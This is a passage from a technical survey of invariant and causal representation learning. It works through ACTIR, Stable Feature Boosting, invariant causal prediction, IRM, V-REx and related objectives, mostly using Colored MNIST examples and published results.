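where the outputs are log-odds. In a new environment, only the linear map $M^e$ has to change, so a small sample can be enough. ACTIR does not need a record of the attribute, but it does need several training environments. During training, it penalises correlation between g and h among examples with the same label, because the anti-causal graph implies that the two parts are independent given the label.

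On a version of Colored MNIST with p = 0.05 and 0.3 in training and 0.9 at test, the invariant part alone scored 70.3%. Adjustment with ten labelled test examples raised accuracy to 85.3%, but the same adjustment left an ERM network at about 27%. Jiang and Veitch chose the training settings using a validation environment with p = 0.8, where colour was also misleading, so the invariant score depends on some advance knowledge of the shift.

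*Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) shows how to make the adjustment without any labels from the new environment. Its method, Stable Feature Boosting, uses the invariant predictor to assign provisional labels Ŷ, then learns how the unstable feature $X_U$ relates to them. Let $\epsilon_0$ and $\epsilon_1$ be the shares of examples with true labels 0 and 1 that receive the correct provisional label. If the stable and unstable features are independent given the true label,

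$$P(Y=1\mid X_U)=\frac{P(\hat Y=1\mid X_U)+\epsilon_0-1}{\epsilon_0+\epsilon_1-1}.$$

In the Colored MNIST test environment, for example, the analyst gives each high digit the provisional label 1 with probability 0.75 and each low digit the same label with probability 0.25. The provisional label is then correct 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²), which the analyst can calculate from the invariant predictor's probabilities if these probabilities are accurate. About 40% of red digits receive the provisional label 1. The formula then gives (0.40 + 0.625 − 1)/(1.25 − 1) = 0.10, which is the true share of red digits with label 1.

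The last step adds the log-odds from shape and colour and subtracts the log-odds of the label's overall frequency. For a red, high digit, shape gives odds of 3 to 1 in favour of label 1 and colour gives odds of 9 to 1 against, so the combined probability of label 1 is 25%. With enough unlabelled data, the combined predictor approaches the best possible one for the new environment, even if the invariant predictor is only slightly better than chance. In the experiment, adaptation raised accuracy from 70.6% to 88.1%.

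The formula assumes that the invariant predictor makes mistakes at the same rate for every value of the unstable feature. Colored MNIST satisfies this by design, but photographs may not. If a network recognises cows by their outline and misses more of them against dark backgrounds, the correction will underestimate how often dark backgrounds contain cows. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* reports a simulation that violates the assumption, in which the method still reached 88.6%, where the maximum possible was 90%. The paper suggests that the violation may have been weak in the test environment, or that some weaker condition is enough, but does not identify one.

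## What it means for a representation to be invariant across environments

The accuracy of the colour rule differs between the two training environments of Colored MNIST. To build a training method on such differences, researchers must state exactly what should stay the same across environments. They usually state this in terms of a representation φ(X), which is what a predictor computes from the input before its last step. The representation can be a single feature, a set of features or the activations in one layer of a network.

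*The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning* (Wang and Veitch, 2022) distinguishes three conditions on distributions. The variable E records which environment an example comes from.

- Marginal invariance requires P(φ(X)) to be the same in every environment, or φ(X) ⊥ E.
- Conditional invariance requires P(φ(X) | Y) to be the same in every environment, or φ(X) ⊥ E | Y.
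- Sufficiency invariance requires P(Y | φ(X)) to be the same in every environment, or Y ⊥ E | φ(X).

### The three conditions on Colored MNIST

Let a colour of 1 mean red and a shape of 1 mean a high digit, and suppose that half of the digits are high. The two training environments then give these figures:

| Feature φ | Environment | P(φ = 1) | P(φ = 1 given Y = 1) | P(Y = 1 given φ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
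| Colour | p = 0.1 | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| Colour | p = 0.2 | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| Shape | Either | 50% | 75% | 75% |

Colour satisfies marginal invariance, because each colour appears in half of the images in both environments, but it violates the other two conditions. Shape satisfies all three. A representation containing both violates all three, including marginal invariance, because shape and colour match in 70% of the images in one environment and 65% in the other.

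Shape does so well only because the labels are balanced. Suppose someone creates another environment by discarding images with label 0 until 80% of the rest have label 1. Among images with the same label, the mix of shapes doesn't change, so conditional invariance still holds. But

$$P(Y=1\mid \text{shape}=1)=\frac{0.8\times0.75}{0.8\times0.75+0.2\times0.25}=\frac{0.60}{0.65}\approx 92\%,$$

up from 75%, so shape now violates sufficiency invariance. It also violates marginal invariance, because 65% of the remaining digits are high.

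The result is different if the new environment contains more high digits, say 90%, and the label still comes from the digit and the same coin. A high digit still has label 1 with probability 75%, so sufficiency invariance holds. Conditional invariance fails because 96% of the images with label 1 now show a high digit. Which condition shape satisfies therefore depends on whether the shift starts with the label or the digit.

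A constant representation is useless, but it satisfies marginal and conditional invariance on any dataset. Patel (2026) proves in *What Environment Invariance Identifies* that a constant representation satisfies sufficiency invariance exactly when the label has the same distribution in every environment.

### Invariant causal prediction

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, use sufficiency invariance to look for the causes of a variable. Their method, invariant causal prediction, starts from a list of measured variables and data from several environments. In its basic form, it assumes that for some subset S* of the variables, the same linear equation holds in every environment e:

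$$Y^e=\mu+X^e\gamma^*+\varepsilon^e$$

The coefficients γ* are zero for variables outside S*. The noise $\varepsilon^e$ is independent of the variables in S* and has the same distribution in every environment. The variables can have any distribution.

This assumption is plausible if the environments differ through interventions on variables other than Y. Such interventions leave the equation for Y unchanged, so the direct causes of Y form a suitable S*. The analyst doesn't need to know which variables changed, or how. But Y must respond to its causes in the same way in every environment, and the basic version also assumes that no hidden variable influences both Y and those causes.

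The method has three steps:

1. For each subset S of the variables, test whether the regression of Y on S is the same in every environment.
2. Keep the subsets that the test does not reject.
3. Report the variables that belong to every subset kept.

Peters and colleagues propose two tests. One predicts the data of each environment from a regression fitted to the others and checks whether the errors are larger than chance would explain. The other, which is faster, fits one regression to the pooled data and compares the mean and variance of the errors across environments.

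Take the chain $X_1$ → Y → $X_2$, where Y is $X_1$ plus noise and $X_2$ is Y plus noise. In environment A, $X_1$ and both noise terms have variance 1. Environment B raises the variance of $X_1$ to 4, and environment C instead raises the noise variance of $X_2$ to 3. With unlimited data, the regressions give:

| Variables in the regression | Result | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Variance of Y | 2 | 5 | 2 |
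| $X_1$ | Weight | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $X_2$ | Weight | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.40 |
| $X_1$ and $X_2$ | Weights | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.75, 0.25 |

With environments A and B, the subsets $\{X_1\}$ and $\{X_1, X_2\}$ pass. They share only $X_1$, so the method correctly returns $X_1$. With A and C, the empty set and $\{X_1\}$ pass. They share no variables, so the method returns none. With all three environments, only $\{X_1\}$ passes.

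The method rarely reports a variable that is not a cause. If each test wrongly rejects a true hypothesis with probability at most α, the reported set Ŝ satisfies

$$P(\hat S\subseteq S^*)\ge 1-\alpha.$$

The proof relies only on the test of S*, which keeps S* with probability at least 1 − α. When it does, the variables shared by all the kept subsets must lie inside S*. Errors in testing other subsets can't change this, so the analyst doesn't need to correct for the number of subsets tested. That number doubles with each added variable, however, and 20 variables have more than a million subsets.

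The guarantee does not cover causes that the method misses, and the reported set can be empty. With only one environment, the set is almost always empty because the empty set passes trivially. It is also empty for the two training environments of Colored MNIST if the variables are shape and colour, because half of the labels are 1 in both environments and so the empty set passes. Adding the environment with 90% high digits solves the problem, because only shape then passes. Adding the one with 80% of labels equal to 1 makes every subset fail, which is a sign that the assumptions do not hold.

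An analyst with a single dataset can sometimes split it into environments. Peters and colleagues show that the guarantee still holds if the split uses a variable that Y does not affect, such as one fixed before Y.

Data from gene-knockout experiments illustrate the test. The activity of one gene, YMR321C, varies more when experimenters have knocked out other genes than when they have not, so the empty set of predictors fails. After accounting for the activity of a second gene, YPL273W, the test finds no significant difference between the two settings. The second gene is therefore a plausible cause, but the method reports it only if every set that passes includes it.

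The requirement that the noise keep the same distribution is strict. In the version of the chain that Arjovsky and colleagues use, the weight on $X_1$ is 1 in both environments, but the variance of the noise in Y also grows from 10 to 20, so invariant causal prediction rejects $X_1$ even though it is the true cause. $X_1$ does satisfy a weaker condition, which requires only that the average label given φ(X) stay the same. For a label that is 0 or 1, the two conditions are equivalent, because the average is the probability of a 1.

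### Which sets of variables are invariant

Peters and colleagues guarantee that the reported variables are causes. Patel describes the whole family of sets that satisfy sufficiency invariance:

$$\mathcal S_{\text{inv}}=\{S:\ \text{PA}(Y)\subseteq S,\ S\cap \text{DE}(Y)=\emptyset\}$$

PA(Y) stands for the direct causes of Y and DE(Y) for its descendants, the variables that Y affects directly or indirectly. An invariant set contains every variable in PA(Y) and none in DE(Y). It may also contain other variables, because once we know the direct causes, a variable that Y does not affect gives no further information about Y. PA(Y) is therefore the smallest invariant set, but usually not the only one.

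The result requires two conditions on the environments. Under parent activation, the distribution of Y given the chosen variables differs between some environments whenever a direct cause of Y is left out. Under descendant activation, it differs whenever a descendant of Y is included. In the chain, environments A and B violate descendant activation because the link from Y to $X_2$ is the same in both, so the set containing $X_1$ and $X_2$ passes the invariance test. Environments A and C violate parent activation because $X_1$ has the same distribution in both, so the empty set passes.

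Parent activation can fail even when the environments shift every cause. If the effect of the causes on Y levels off, a large shift in one cause can push Y to its ceiling, where shifts in the others no longer affect it. Patel acknowledges that an analyst cannot tell from data whether shifts are hidden in this way.

Patel confirmed the description in simulations with eight variables, three of them direct causes. With 1,000 samples, the test accepted the set of direct causes in every run, as well as every set that added a variable unaffected by Y to them. It rejected every set that lacked some of the causes and every descendant tested alone. Finding the direct causes requires many correct decisions at once. The share of runs in which the smallest accepted set could be the right one rose from 38% with 500 samples to 88% with 2,000. These percentages come from only eight simulated models.

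The more serious difficulty is the test itself. Patel ran several tests on the true set of direct causes, where every rejection is an error, and set each to make such errors 5% of the time:

| Test | Wrongly rejects the true causes | Detects a missing cause | Detects an added descendant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare errors among examples with similar predictions | 49.3% | 98% | 81% |
| Generalised covariance measure | 100% | 100% | 100% |
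| Richer regression, compare errors among examples with similar inputs | 6.7% | 100% | 28% |

The first column of figures gives error rates for linear data. The first test fails because examples with similar predictions can have very different inputs. When the inputs shift between environments, the regression is inaccurate in different places in each one, and the test wrongly counts this as a change in how Y depends on its causes. The generalised covariance measure requires an estimate of the probability of each environment given the inputs. This estimate becomes unreliable when interventions are strong, because the environment can then almost be identified from the inputs.

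Such errors undermine the guarantee of invariant causal prediction, which depends on the test's error rate. If the test wrongly rejects the true set 49.3% of the time, the guaranteed probability of reporting only causes falls from 95% to about 51%. Environments also have to differ substantially for invariance to be informative, but large differences make the tests unreliable.

Patel chose the third test, whose error rate was between 6.0% and 8.7% across the three kinds of data tried. The test misses 72% of the added descendants. Patel argues that these misses don't matter for finding causes, because the search starts with small sets and accepts the direct causes before it reaches any set with a descendant added. They matter more to someone who wants a predictor and accepts any invariant set, because a predictor that relies on a descendant can fail badly after an intervention.

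In a harder simulation, with 1,000 variables, four direct causes and a sample size of 2,000, the smallest accepted set was exactly right in three of eight runs. The variables shared by all accepted sets included no false causes at that sample size, but they did at a sample size of 1,000, because the test had sometimes rejected the true set. All of Patel's evidence is synthetic. Attempts to build a benchmark with real data failed because the test was no longer calibrated on that data.

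### From listed variables to learned features

Invariant causal prediction needs a list of meaningful variables. In photographs of animals, the variables are pixel colours, and no fixed subset of pixels shows the animal in every picture. Koyama and Yamaguchi therefore apply sufficiency invariance to any function h(X) of the input. Among the functions that satisfy it, they look for the one that carries the most information about the label.

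They also prove that the resulting predictor has the lowest worst-case loss when, for every possible environment, there is another possible environment in which h(X) and the label are related as before, but the rest of the input doesn't help predict the label once h(X) is known. Their example is a photograph of a dog on grass. A photographer could reproduce the wind and light in a studio and photograph the same dog in front of a green screen, so that only the dog's appearance indicates the species.

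In Colored MNIST, colour carries no information about the label when p = 0.5, so no predictor can have a lower expected loss in that environment than the best one based on shape. The shape predictor has the same loss at every p, so no other predictor can have a lower worst-case loss. The argument fails if p can only be between 0.1 and 0.2, because the colour rule is then more accurate than the shape predictor in every possible environment.

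### Matching the condition to the causal structure

Invariant causal prediction uses sufficiency invariance because its environments never intervene on the label. Wang and Veitch ask which condition is right for other kinds of data. One of their examples is a model that screens photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease. Its performance varied across 11 clinics in Thailand, partly because of lighting, worn cameras and inconsistent use of eye drops.

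In their framework, nobody has recorded these nuisance factors, which together form Z. They affect the photograph but not the disease. An unobserved variable U links them to the disease, for example if staff leave the light on more often for patients who see badly. The environments differ only in the distribution of U. The ideal representation is counterfactually invariant to Z, so it uses only $X_Z^\perp$, the part of the input that Z does not affect. Wang and Veitch prove that three families of causal graphs fit this description, and that such a representation satisfies a different condition in each:

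| Structure | Example | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-causal | Eye disease from a photograph, at several clinics | Conditional invariance |
| Confounded outcome | Helpfulness from the text of a review, for several types of product | Marginal invariance |
| Confounded descendant | Disease from tests that measure both its causes and its effects, at several hospitals | Sufficiency invariance |

The conditions follow from the paths between the environment and $X_Z^\perp$. In the anti-causal case, the path is E → U → Y → $X_Z^\perp$, and conditioning on Y blocks it. When the outcome is confounded, the path is E → U → Y ← $X_Z^\perp$. Y is a collider, so the path is blocked unless we condition on Y. In the confounded-descendant case, $X_Z^\perp$ consists of the causes of Y, and the environment can influence Y only through them, so conditioning on them separates Y from E.

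As with the signatures for a recorded attribute, satisfying the matching condition does not guarantee counterfactual invariance, and enforcing the wrong condition can increase reliance on the nuisance factors.

Wang and Veitch demonstrate this on Colored MNIST reduced to two bits, one for shape and one for colour. They trained predictors with invariant risk minimisation (IRM), an objective that enforces a weakened form of sufficiency invariance. They also tried IRM after reweighting the examples so that every environment had the same label frequencies. p ranged from 0.05 to 0.2 across four training environments.

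When the label frequency varied between environments and shape followed from the label, ordinary IRM relied on colour, while reweighted IRM used almost only shape and reached the best possible test accuracy of 75%. When the share of high digits varied and the label followed from shape, ordinary IRM used only shape, and reweighted IRM gave every image the same score.

The 90% environment shows why reweighting can hurt. About 70% of its images have label 1. Reweighting them to equal label frequencies lowers P(Y = 1 | shape = 1) from 75% to 56%, so a stable relationship no longer looks stable. Wang and Veitch point out that people who use IRM routinely balance labels, often without documenting it. Wang and Veitch regard this balancing as a change in the assumed causal structure, although it looks like a harmless detail of training. The problem doesn't show up in the original Colored MNIST because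 its labels are balanced in every environment, and both causal directions fit its data.

The three structures also provide different guarantees in a new environment. When the descendants are confounded, the best predictor based on the causes of Y is the same in every environment. For anti-causal data, the loss changes only with the label frequencies. If label 1 goes from 50% to 80% of the data, its contribution to the loss is multiplied by 1.6 and label 0's by 0.4, so the total grows by at most 60%. When the outcome is confounded, there is no guarantee without further assumptions, such as an additive effect of U.

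Data augmentation avoids having to choose a condition. Wang and Veitch prove that forcing a representation to stay the same under every possible change to Z gives the best counterfactually invariant predictor in all three structures. But someone has to know the nuisance factors and be able to change them without changing anything relevant. Recolouring a photograph of a bird, for example, can make the bird look like another species.

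### Why an environment is not an attribute

Conditional invariance, φ(X) ⊥ E | Y, has the same form as the signature for anti-causal data, f(X) ⊥ Z | Y, with the environment E replacing the attribute Z. Veitch and colleagues call this match "essentially a coincidence". In their example, Z is the score of a review and E is the website that published it. The prediction would not need to stay the same if the review had come from another website. The website matters only because the link between score and label differs from site to site. The two formulas agree because conditioning on the label happens to block the paths from both variables.

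In Colored MNIST, the attribute is the colour of a digit and the environment is the batch of images made with a particular p. Both colours occur in every environment, and the two kinds of test can disagree:

- The colour rule satisfies marginal invariance across environments, although colour completely determines its output.
- If p is 0.1 in both environments, every representation satisfies all three environmental conditions, including one that consists only of colour. The conditional test with recorded colours would still reject it.
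- If the coin that creates label noise flips 25% of labels in one environment and 10% in the other, shape violates conditional and sufficiency invariance. Repainting a digit still never changes its shape.

A data source can serve as an attribute if it affects the input in distinctive ways, as a hospital does in the clinical notes that Tan and colleagues study. An analyst can then ask how the same note would have read if it had been written at the other hospital. Environmental invariance conditions do not determine such counterfactuals for single examples, and Peters and colleagues point out that invariant causal prediction does not require them.

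## Training objectives that use several environments

Researchers turn an environmental condition into a training objective by penalising departures from it. For a representation φ and a classifier w on top of it, most of these objectives have the form

$$\min_{\phi,w}\ \sum_e R^e(w\circ\phi)+\lambda\cdot\text{penalty},$$

where w∘φ means applying φ first and then w.

### Aligning the features

Domain-adversarial training enforces marginal invariance, the condition that P(φ(X)) be the same in every environment. It works like adversarial training against a recorded attribute, except that the second network d, the discriminator, guesses the environment:

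$$\min_{\phi,w}\ \max_d\ \sum_e\Big(R^e(w\circ\phi)-\lambda\,E\big[\ell(d(\phi(X^e)),e)\big]\Big)$$

Each training step draws a batch from every environment and updates d to predict the environments better. It then updates w to predict the labels better, and φ both to improve the label predictions and to make d's predictions worse. If the features have the same distribution in every environment, d can do no better than chance.

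MMD alignment enforces the same condition without a second network. Its penalty is the MMD between the features of each pair of environments:

$$\sum_{e<e'}\text{MMD}\big(P(\phi(X^e)),\,P(\phi(X^{e'}))\big)$$

A training step adds this distance, computed on the current batches, to the label loss and updates φ and w to reduce the total.

On Colored MNIST, both penalties favour colour, which is the wrong feature. A representation that contains only colour or only shape satisfies marginal invariance, but one that contains both does not. The network can avoid the penalty by dropping either feature, and dropping shape reduces accuracy less.

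Marginal alignment also reduces accuracy when label frequencies differ between environments. Suppose label 1 makes up half of one environment and 90% of another. If φ(X) has the same distribution in both, the predictions do too. A classifier that is perfect in the first environment then predicts label 1 half of the time in the second, so its accuracy there is at most 60%. Arjovsky and colleagues, who use this example, put the limit at 20%, which appears to be a mistake. They point out that ordinary training on the first environment alone would produce a classifier that works in both.

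Conditional alignment makes the comparison separately for each label, which enforces the condition that P(φ(X) | Y) be the same in every environment:

$$\sum_y\sum_{e<e'}\text{MMD}\big(P(\phi(X^e)\mid Y^e=y),\,P(\phi(X^{e'})\mid Y^{e'}=y)\big)$$

In conditional alignment, each training step groups the batch by label before computing the distances. The adversarial version gives the discriminator the label as well as the features. This penalty detects colour in Colored MNIST because colour violates conditional invariance. Arjovsky and colleagues accept that conditional alignment could in principle solve Colored MNIST as well as their method, but it would fail if the mix of digits also changed.

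Comparing environments gives a much weaker signal than comparing recorded colours. With the Gaussian kernel used earlier, the colour rule has a conditional penalty of about 0.18 across the two environments, compared with 1.77 between red and green digits. With the average error rate as the loss, λ therefore has to exceed about 0.56, instead of 0.06, for the shape rule to have a lower total than the colour rule.

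### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) aims at sufficiency invariance, the condition that P(Y | φ(X)) be the same in every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues state it as a constrained problem:

$$\min_{\phi,w}\ \sum_e R^e(w\circ\phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R^e(\bar w\circ\phi)\ \text{ for every training environment } e$$

The constraint requires a single classifier w to be the best one on top of φ in every training environment. With cross-entropy and no restriction on w, this amounts to Y ⊥ E | φ(X), as Lopez-Paz (2026) notes in *Against All Likelihood*. With squared loss, only the average label given φ(X) has to be the same across environments.

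Researchers call this problem bilevel because each constraint contains its own minimisation. To check a candidate φ exactly, a program would have to train a classifier to completion in every environment. It would have to repeat this training after each small change to φ.

Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replace the constraints with a penalty. The most obvious penalty, the distance between w and the best classifier in each environment, is discontinuous. An example is the linear chain $X_1$ → Y → $X_2$ with noise variance 10, representation φ = $(X_1, cX_2)$, and w fixed at (1, 0) so that the predictor uses only $X_1$. The best weight on $cX_2$ is 0.91/c, which is 9.1 when c = 0.1 and 91 when c = 0.01. At c = 0, the second feature vanishes and the best classifier is w itself. The penalty therefore grows without limit as c approaches its correct value, 0, and drops to zero only when c reaches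 it, so gradient descent would move c away from 0.

The slope of the loss is a better measure. If w is already the best classifier in an environment, the gradient of the loss with respect to w is zero there. This leaves a loophole, because shrinking φ and enlarging w by the same factor makes the gradient smaller without changing any prediction. Arjovsky and colleagues close it by fixing w at the number 1, so that φ becomes the whole predictor. The result is IRMv1:

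$$\min_\phi\ \sum_e\Big(R^e(\phi)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w\mid w=1}R^e(w\cdot\phi)\big\|^2\Big)$$

The penalty for an environment is zero if scaling all outputs slightly up or down by the same factor would not reduce the loss there. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, for linear predictors and a convex loss, a zero penalty in every environment is equivalent to the original constraint. For other predictors, a zero penalty is a weaker requirement.

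One training step goes as follows:

1. Draw two separate batches from each environment.
2. On each batch, compute the loss of w·φ(X) at w = 1 and its derivative with respect to w.
3. Multiply the two derivatives from each environment to estimate the squared derivative.
4. Add the losses and λ times these products, then update φ and leave w at 1.

The second batch prevents a bias, because squaring a single noisy derivative would give a positive penalty on average even if the true derivative were zero.

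### The IRMv1 penalty on Colored MNIST

A small version of Colored MNIST shows which predictors IRMv1 accepts. Code label, shape and colour as +1 or −1, and consider only predictors of the form f = a·shape + b·colour, with half the squared error as the loss. The correlation between shape and label is 0.5 in both training environments. The correlation between colour and label, c, is 0.8 in one and 0.6 in the other. Shape and colour are independent given the label, so their own correlation is 0.5c. The derivative in IRMv1 is then

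$$E[f^2]-E[fY]=a^2+b^2+abc-0.5a-bc.$$

It must be zero for both values of c. Subtracting one equation from the other gives 0.2·b(a − 1) = 0, so either b = 0 or a = 1. If a = 1, the equation becomes b² + 0.5 = 0, which has no real solution. If b = 0, it becomes a(a − 0.5) = 0, so a is 0 or 0.5. The penalty is therefore zero in both environments only when f = 0 or when a = 0.5 and b = 0.

| Predictor | a | b | Loss, c = 0.8 / 0.6 | Derivative, c = 0.8 / 0.6 |
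|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.29 | 0.60 | 0.167 / 0.269 | −0.042 / 0.042 |
| Best with colour only | 0 | 0.70 | 0.185 / 0.325 | −0.070 / 0.070 |
| Best with shape only | 0.50 | 0 | 0.375 / 0.375 | 0 / 0 |
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0.500 / 0.500 | 0 / 0 |

The shape predictor has a lower loss than the zero predictor, so the loss term selects it.

At the ERM solution, the derivatives have opposite signs because larger outputs would reduce the loss where colour is more reliable and increase it where colour is less reliable. One step of gradient descent from there, with λ = 100 and a learning rate of 0.01, raises a from 0.29 to 0.30 and lowers b from 0.60 to 0.59.

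λ has to be large because the ERM solution violates the condition only slightly. Its total penalty is 0.0036, while the shape predictor's losses add up to 0.31 more. The shape predictor therefore beats the ERM solution only if λ is above about 87. Even then, the best predictor keeps some colour, with b close to 105/λ when λ is large. In the sample code that Arjovsky and colleagues give for a linear problem, the penalty counts 100,000 times as much as the error.

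Another difficulty is that a large λ creates a local minimum near the zero predictor, and training that starts nearby can get stuck there. Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledge that the objective is sensitive to where training starts.

### When a penalty removes a feature completely

The small weight on colour that remains is an example of a wider pattern. Wang, He and Cui (2026), in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, study a simple model in which the predictor's weight on a feature is the product of two numbers, one in the representation and one in the classifier. Near zero, a penalty on the first number is of the same order as the benefit of using the feature, so it can cancel that benefit entirely. A penalty on the product is of a higher order, so a small enough weight is always worth keeping. The final weight is

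$$\frac{\max\big(0,\ s-\sqrt{\mu(\mu+\lambda_2\gamma)}\big)}{m+\lambda_4\gamma}.$$

Here s is the strength of the feature's link to the label, γ is its sensitivity to the environment, and m is the curvature of the loss. Weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, has strength μ. The penalty on the representation has strength λ₂, and the penalty on the product has strength λ₄.

With s = 0.7, μ = 0.1 and m = γ = 1, the weight is 0.6 without either penalty. Setting λ₂ to 4.8 reduces it to zero. Setting λ₄ to 4.8 reduces it only to 0.10, and even λ₄ = 100 leaves 0.006. According to Wang, He and Cui, an MMD penalty can remove a feature if it matches average features, but can only shrink it if it matches covariances alone. Their experiments with small models and an MNIST-based task support the distinction. Either penalty can act on a shortcut only if the statistic it matches differs between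 training environments. In Colored MNIST, average colour is the same in both training environments, so matching average features would not reduce the model's reliance on colour.

### Risk extrapolation

V-REx compares only the losses in the training environments. Krueger and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, define it as

$$\min_f\ \sum_e R^e(f)+\beta\,\text{Var}\big(R^1(f),\dots,R^m(f)\big),$$

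where m is the number of training environments. The condition it enforces is that the risk be the same in all of them. In a training step, the program computes the average loss on a batch from each environment, adds β times the variance of these averages, and updates f.

On Colored MNIST, the colour rule has error rates of 10% and 20% in the two environments, and the shape rule has 25% in both. The errors sum to 0.30 for colour and 0.50 for shape, so ERM selects the colour rule. The variance is 0.0025 for colour and zero for shape. When the variance is multiplied by β and added to the sum, the shape rule has the lower total if β is above 80. Switching to the shape rule raises the error in both environments, but more in the easier one. Group DRO, which minimises the worse of the two error rates, would still select the colour rule, because its worse rate is 20% and the shape rule's is 25%.

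"Extrapolation" refers to what happens beyond the training environments. There, the colour rule's error keeps rising at the same rate as p, reaching 90% in the test environment. The test distribution is 8 times the second training distribution minus 7 times the first. A related objective, MM-REx, minimises the largest risk over such weighted combinations of the training distributions, allowing negative weights up to a chosen limit. For two environments, this objective equals the larger risk plus a multiple of the absolute difference between the two risks.

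Equal risks are the wrong goal when one environment is noisier than another. In the linear chain with noise variances of 10 and 20, the correct predictor, which uses only $X_1$, has mean squared errors of 10 and 20. A predictor with weights of 0.09 on $X_1$ and 0.91 on $X_2$ has errors of about 0.91 and 0.99. The second predictor scores better on the V-REx objective because its errors are lower and closer together, although an intervention on $X_2$ can make its error large. IRM does not penalize the correct predictor, because the best weight on $X_1$ is 1 in both environments. Krueger and colleagues report that V-REx performs poorly on data of this kind.

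The V-REx penalty weight β matters as much as λ does in IRMv1. *Risk Variance Penalization* (Xie, Ye and colleagues, 2020) slightly modifies the V-REx penalty and offers a theory-based scheme for tuning its strength.

### Results on Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRMv1 on Colored MNIST in 2019. Krueger and colleagues later replaced its penalty with that of V-REx and kept all other settings. The table gives accuracy in percent, with standard deviations where the papers report them:

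| Method | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4 ± 0.2 | 17.1 ± 0.6 |
| IRM | 70.8 ± 0.9 | 66.9 ± 2.5 |
| V-REx | 71.5 ± 1.0 | 68.7 ± 0.9 |
| ERM on grey images | 73.5 ± 0.2 | 73.0 ± 0.4 |
| Best possible invariant predictor | 75 | 75 |

IRM lowers training accuracy by about 17 points and raises test accuracy by about 50, to within 6 points of a network given no colour information. The IRM network is not fully invariant, because the probability of label 1 at a given output still differs between environments when the outputs are extreme. Arjovsky and colleagues suspect this happens because few images produce such outputs.

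This 2019 result is synthetic. Krueger and colleagues also note that some results in their own comparison came from tuning on the test set. They then tested the methods on the DomainBed benchmark suite's version of Colored MNIST, choosing settings with data from the training environments alone, and average accuracy was 52.0% for ERM, 51.8% for IRM and 52.1% for V-REx. Lopez-Paz, who co-wrote the IRM paper, now describes the evidence that IRM is better than ERM as "limited".

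Krueger and colleagues also tried three harder variants, in which the training environments also differed in their mix of classes, digits or shades of colour. V-REx did better than IRM in all three, but neither was reliable. In a search over 340 settings under strong imbalance, IRM never beat chance, and V-REx beat chance in only 4.4% of trials for classes, 23.7% for digits and 2.0% for shades of colour.

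IRMv1 did better on linear data that satisfied its assumptions more closely. Arjovsky and colleagues extended the chain to ten causes and ten effects of the label, sometimes adding a hidden confounder or mixing all the inputs together. Trained on three environments of 1,000 examples each, IRM estimated the weights more accurately than ERM or invariant causal prediction in all eight versions, and its errors were orders of magnitude smaller than ERM's in most of them.

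### Later variants

The later *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2020) keeps IRM's goal but gives each environment its own classifier $w^e$ and predicts with the average of these classifiers. Training updates the classifiers in turn, each to reduce the averaged classifier's loss in its own environment. Training has reached a Nash equilibrium when changing any one classifier alone would not reduce the loss in its environment.

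In the small version of Colored MNIST, suppose the representation contains only colour. The best average of the two classifiers' weights is 0.8 in the first environment and 0.6 in the second. If both weights start at 0.7, the first changes to 0.9 to bring the average to 0.8. The second then changes to 0.3 to bring the average to 0.6, the first changes to 1.3, and the weights never converge. If the representation contains only shape, the best average is 0.5 in both environments, so both weights can stay at 0.5.

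Ahuja and colleagues prove that the equilibria give exactly the predictors that satisfy IRM's constraint, provided that sums and multiples of allowed classifiers are also allowed. Under this condition, changing one environment's classifier can turn the average into any allowed classifier. At equilibrium, no such change improves on the average in that environment, so the average is optimal in every environment. The result covers nonlinear classifiers, whereas IRMv1 uses a fixed linear one. Ahuja and colleagues report accuracy similar to or better than IRM's, with much less variation between runs.

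The information-bottleneck version of IRM adds a second penalty, which limits how much information the representation carries. In practice, this penalty is often the variance of the features:

$$\min_\phi\ \sum_e\Big(R^e(\phi)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w\mid w=1}R^e(w\cdot\phi)\big\|^2\Big)+\eta\,\text{Var}(\phi(X))$$

A training step is the same as in IRMv1, except that it also computes this variance on the batch. The extra penalty is meant for cases where several predictors satisfy IRM's constraint. For example, if Colored MNIST had no label noise, the sign of shape alone and the sign of shape + 0.5·colour would both be right on every training image. In the pooled training data, shape + 0.5·colour carries about 1.6 bits of information and shape alone carries only 1 bit, so a bottleneck favours shape alone.

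*On the Limits of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction for Out-of-Distribution Generalisation* (2026) starts from an objective based on how compactly features can be encoded. It replaces IRM's common classifier with a common coding operator that must be optimal in every training environment, and analyses whether this requirement excludes unstable predictors.

All of these objectives commit the analyst to one condition in advance. The method in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, from 2026, instead measures violations of all three with a kernel measure of dependence:

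$$V_1=\text{HSIC}(\phi(X),E\mid Y),\quad V_2=\text{HSIC}(Y,E\mid\phi(X)),\quad V_3=\text{HSIC}(\phi(X),E)$$

It then minimises the worst training risk plus a soft minimum of the three violations:

$$\min_{\phi,w}\ \max_e R^e(w\circ\phi)-\frac{\lambda}{t}\log\sum_{k=1}^{3}\exp(-tV_k)$$

In each training step, the condition that φ comes closest to satisfying gets the most weight. With violations of 0.01, 0.2 and 0.3 and t = 10, the weights are 83%, 12% and 5%. During training, t gradually increases, which concentrates the weight on a single condition.

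A predictor can therefore satisfy the penalty while relying on a spurious feature. On Colored MNIST, a predictor that uses only colour satisfies marginal invariance, so $V_3$ is zero and the penalty is negligible when t is large. Its worst training error is 20%, compared with 25% for a predictor that uses only shape, so the objective does little to favour shape.

In the paper's own test on Colored MNIST, the method reached 45.2% accuracy, compared with 27.2% for ERM and 21.3% for IRM. Its score was still below the 50% expected from random guessing, even though the experimenters chose λ by accuracy in the test environment. They used only 5,000 images per training environment and a different network, so these figures are not comparable with those from 2019.

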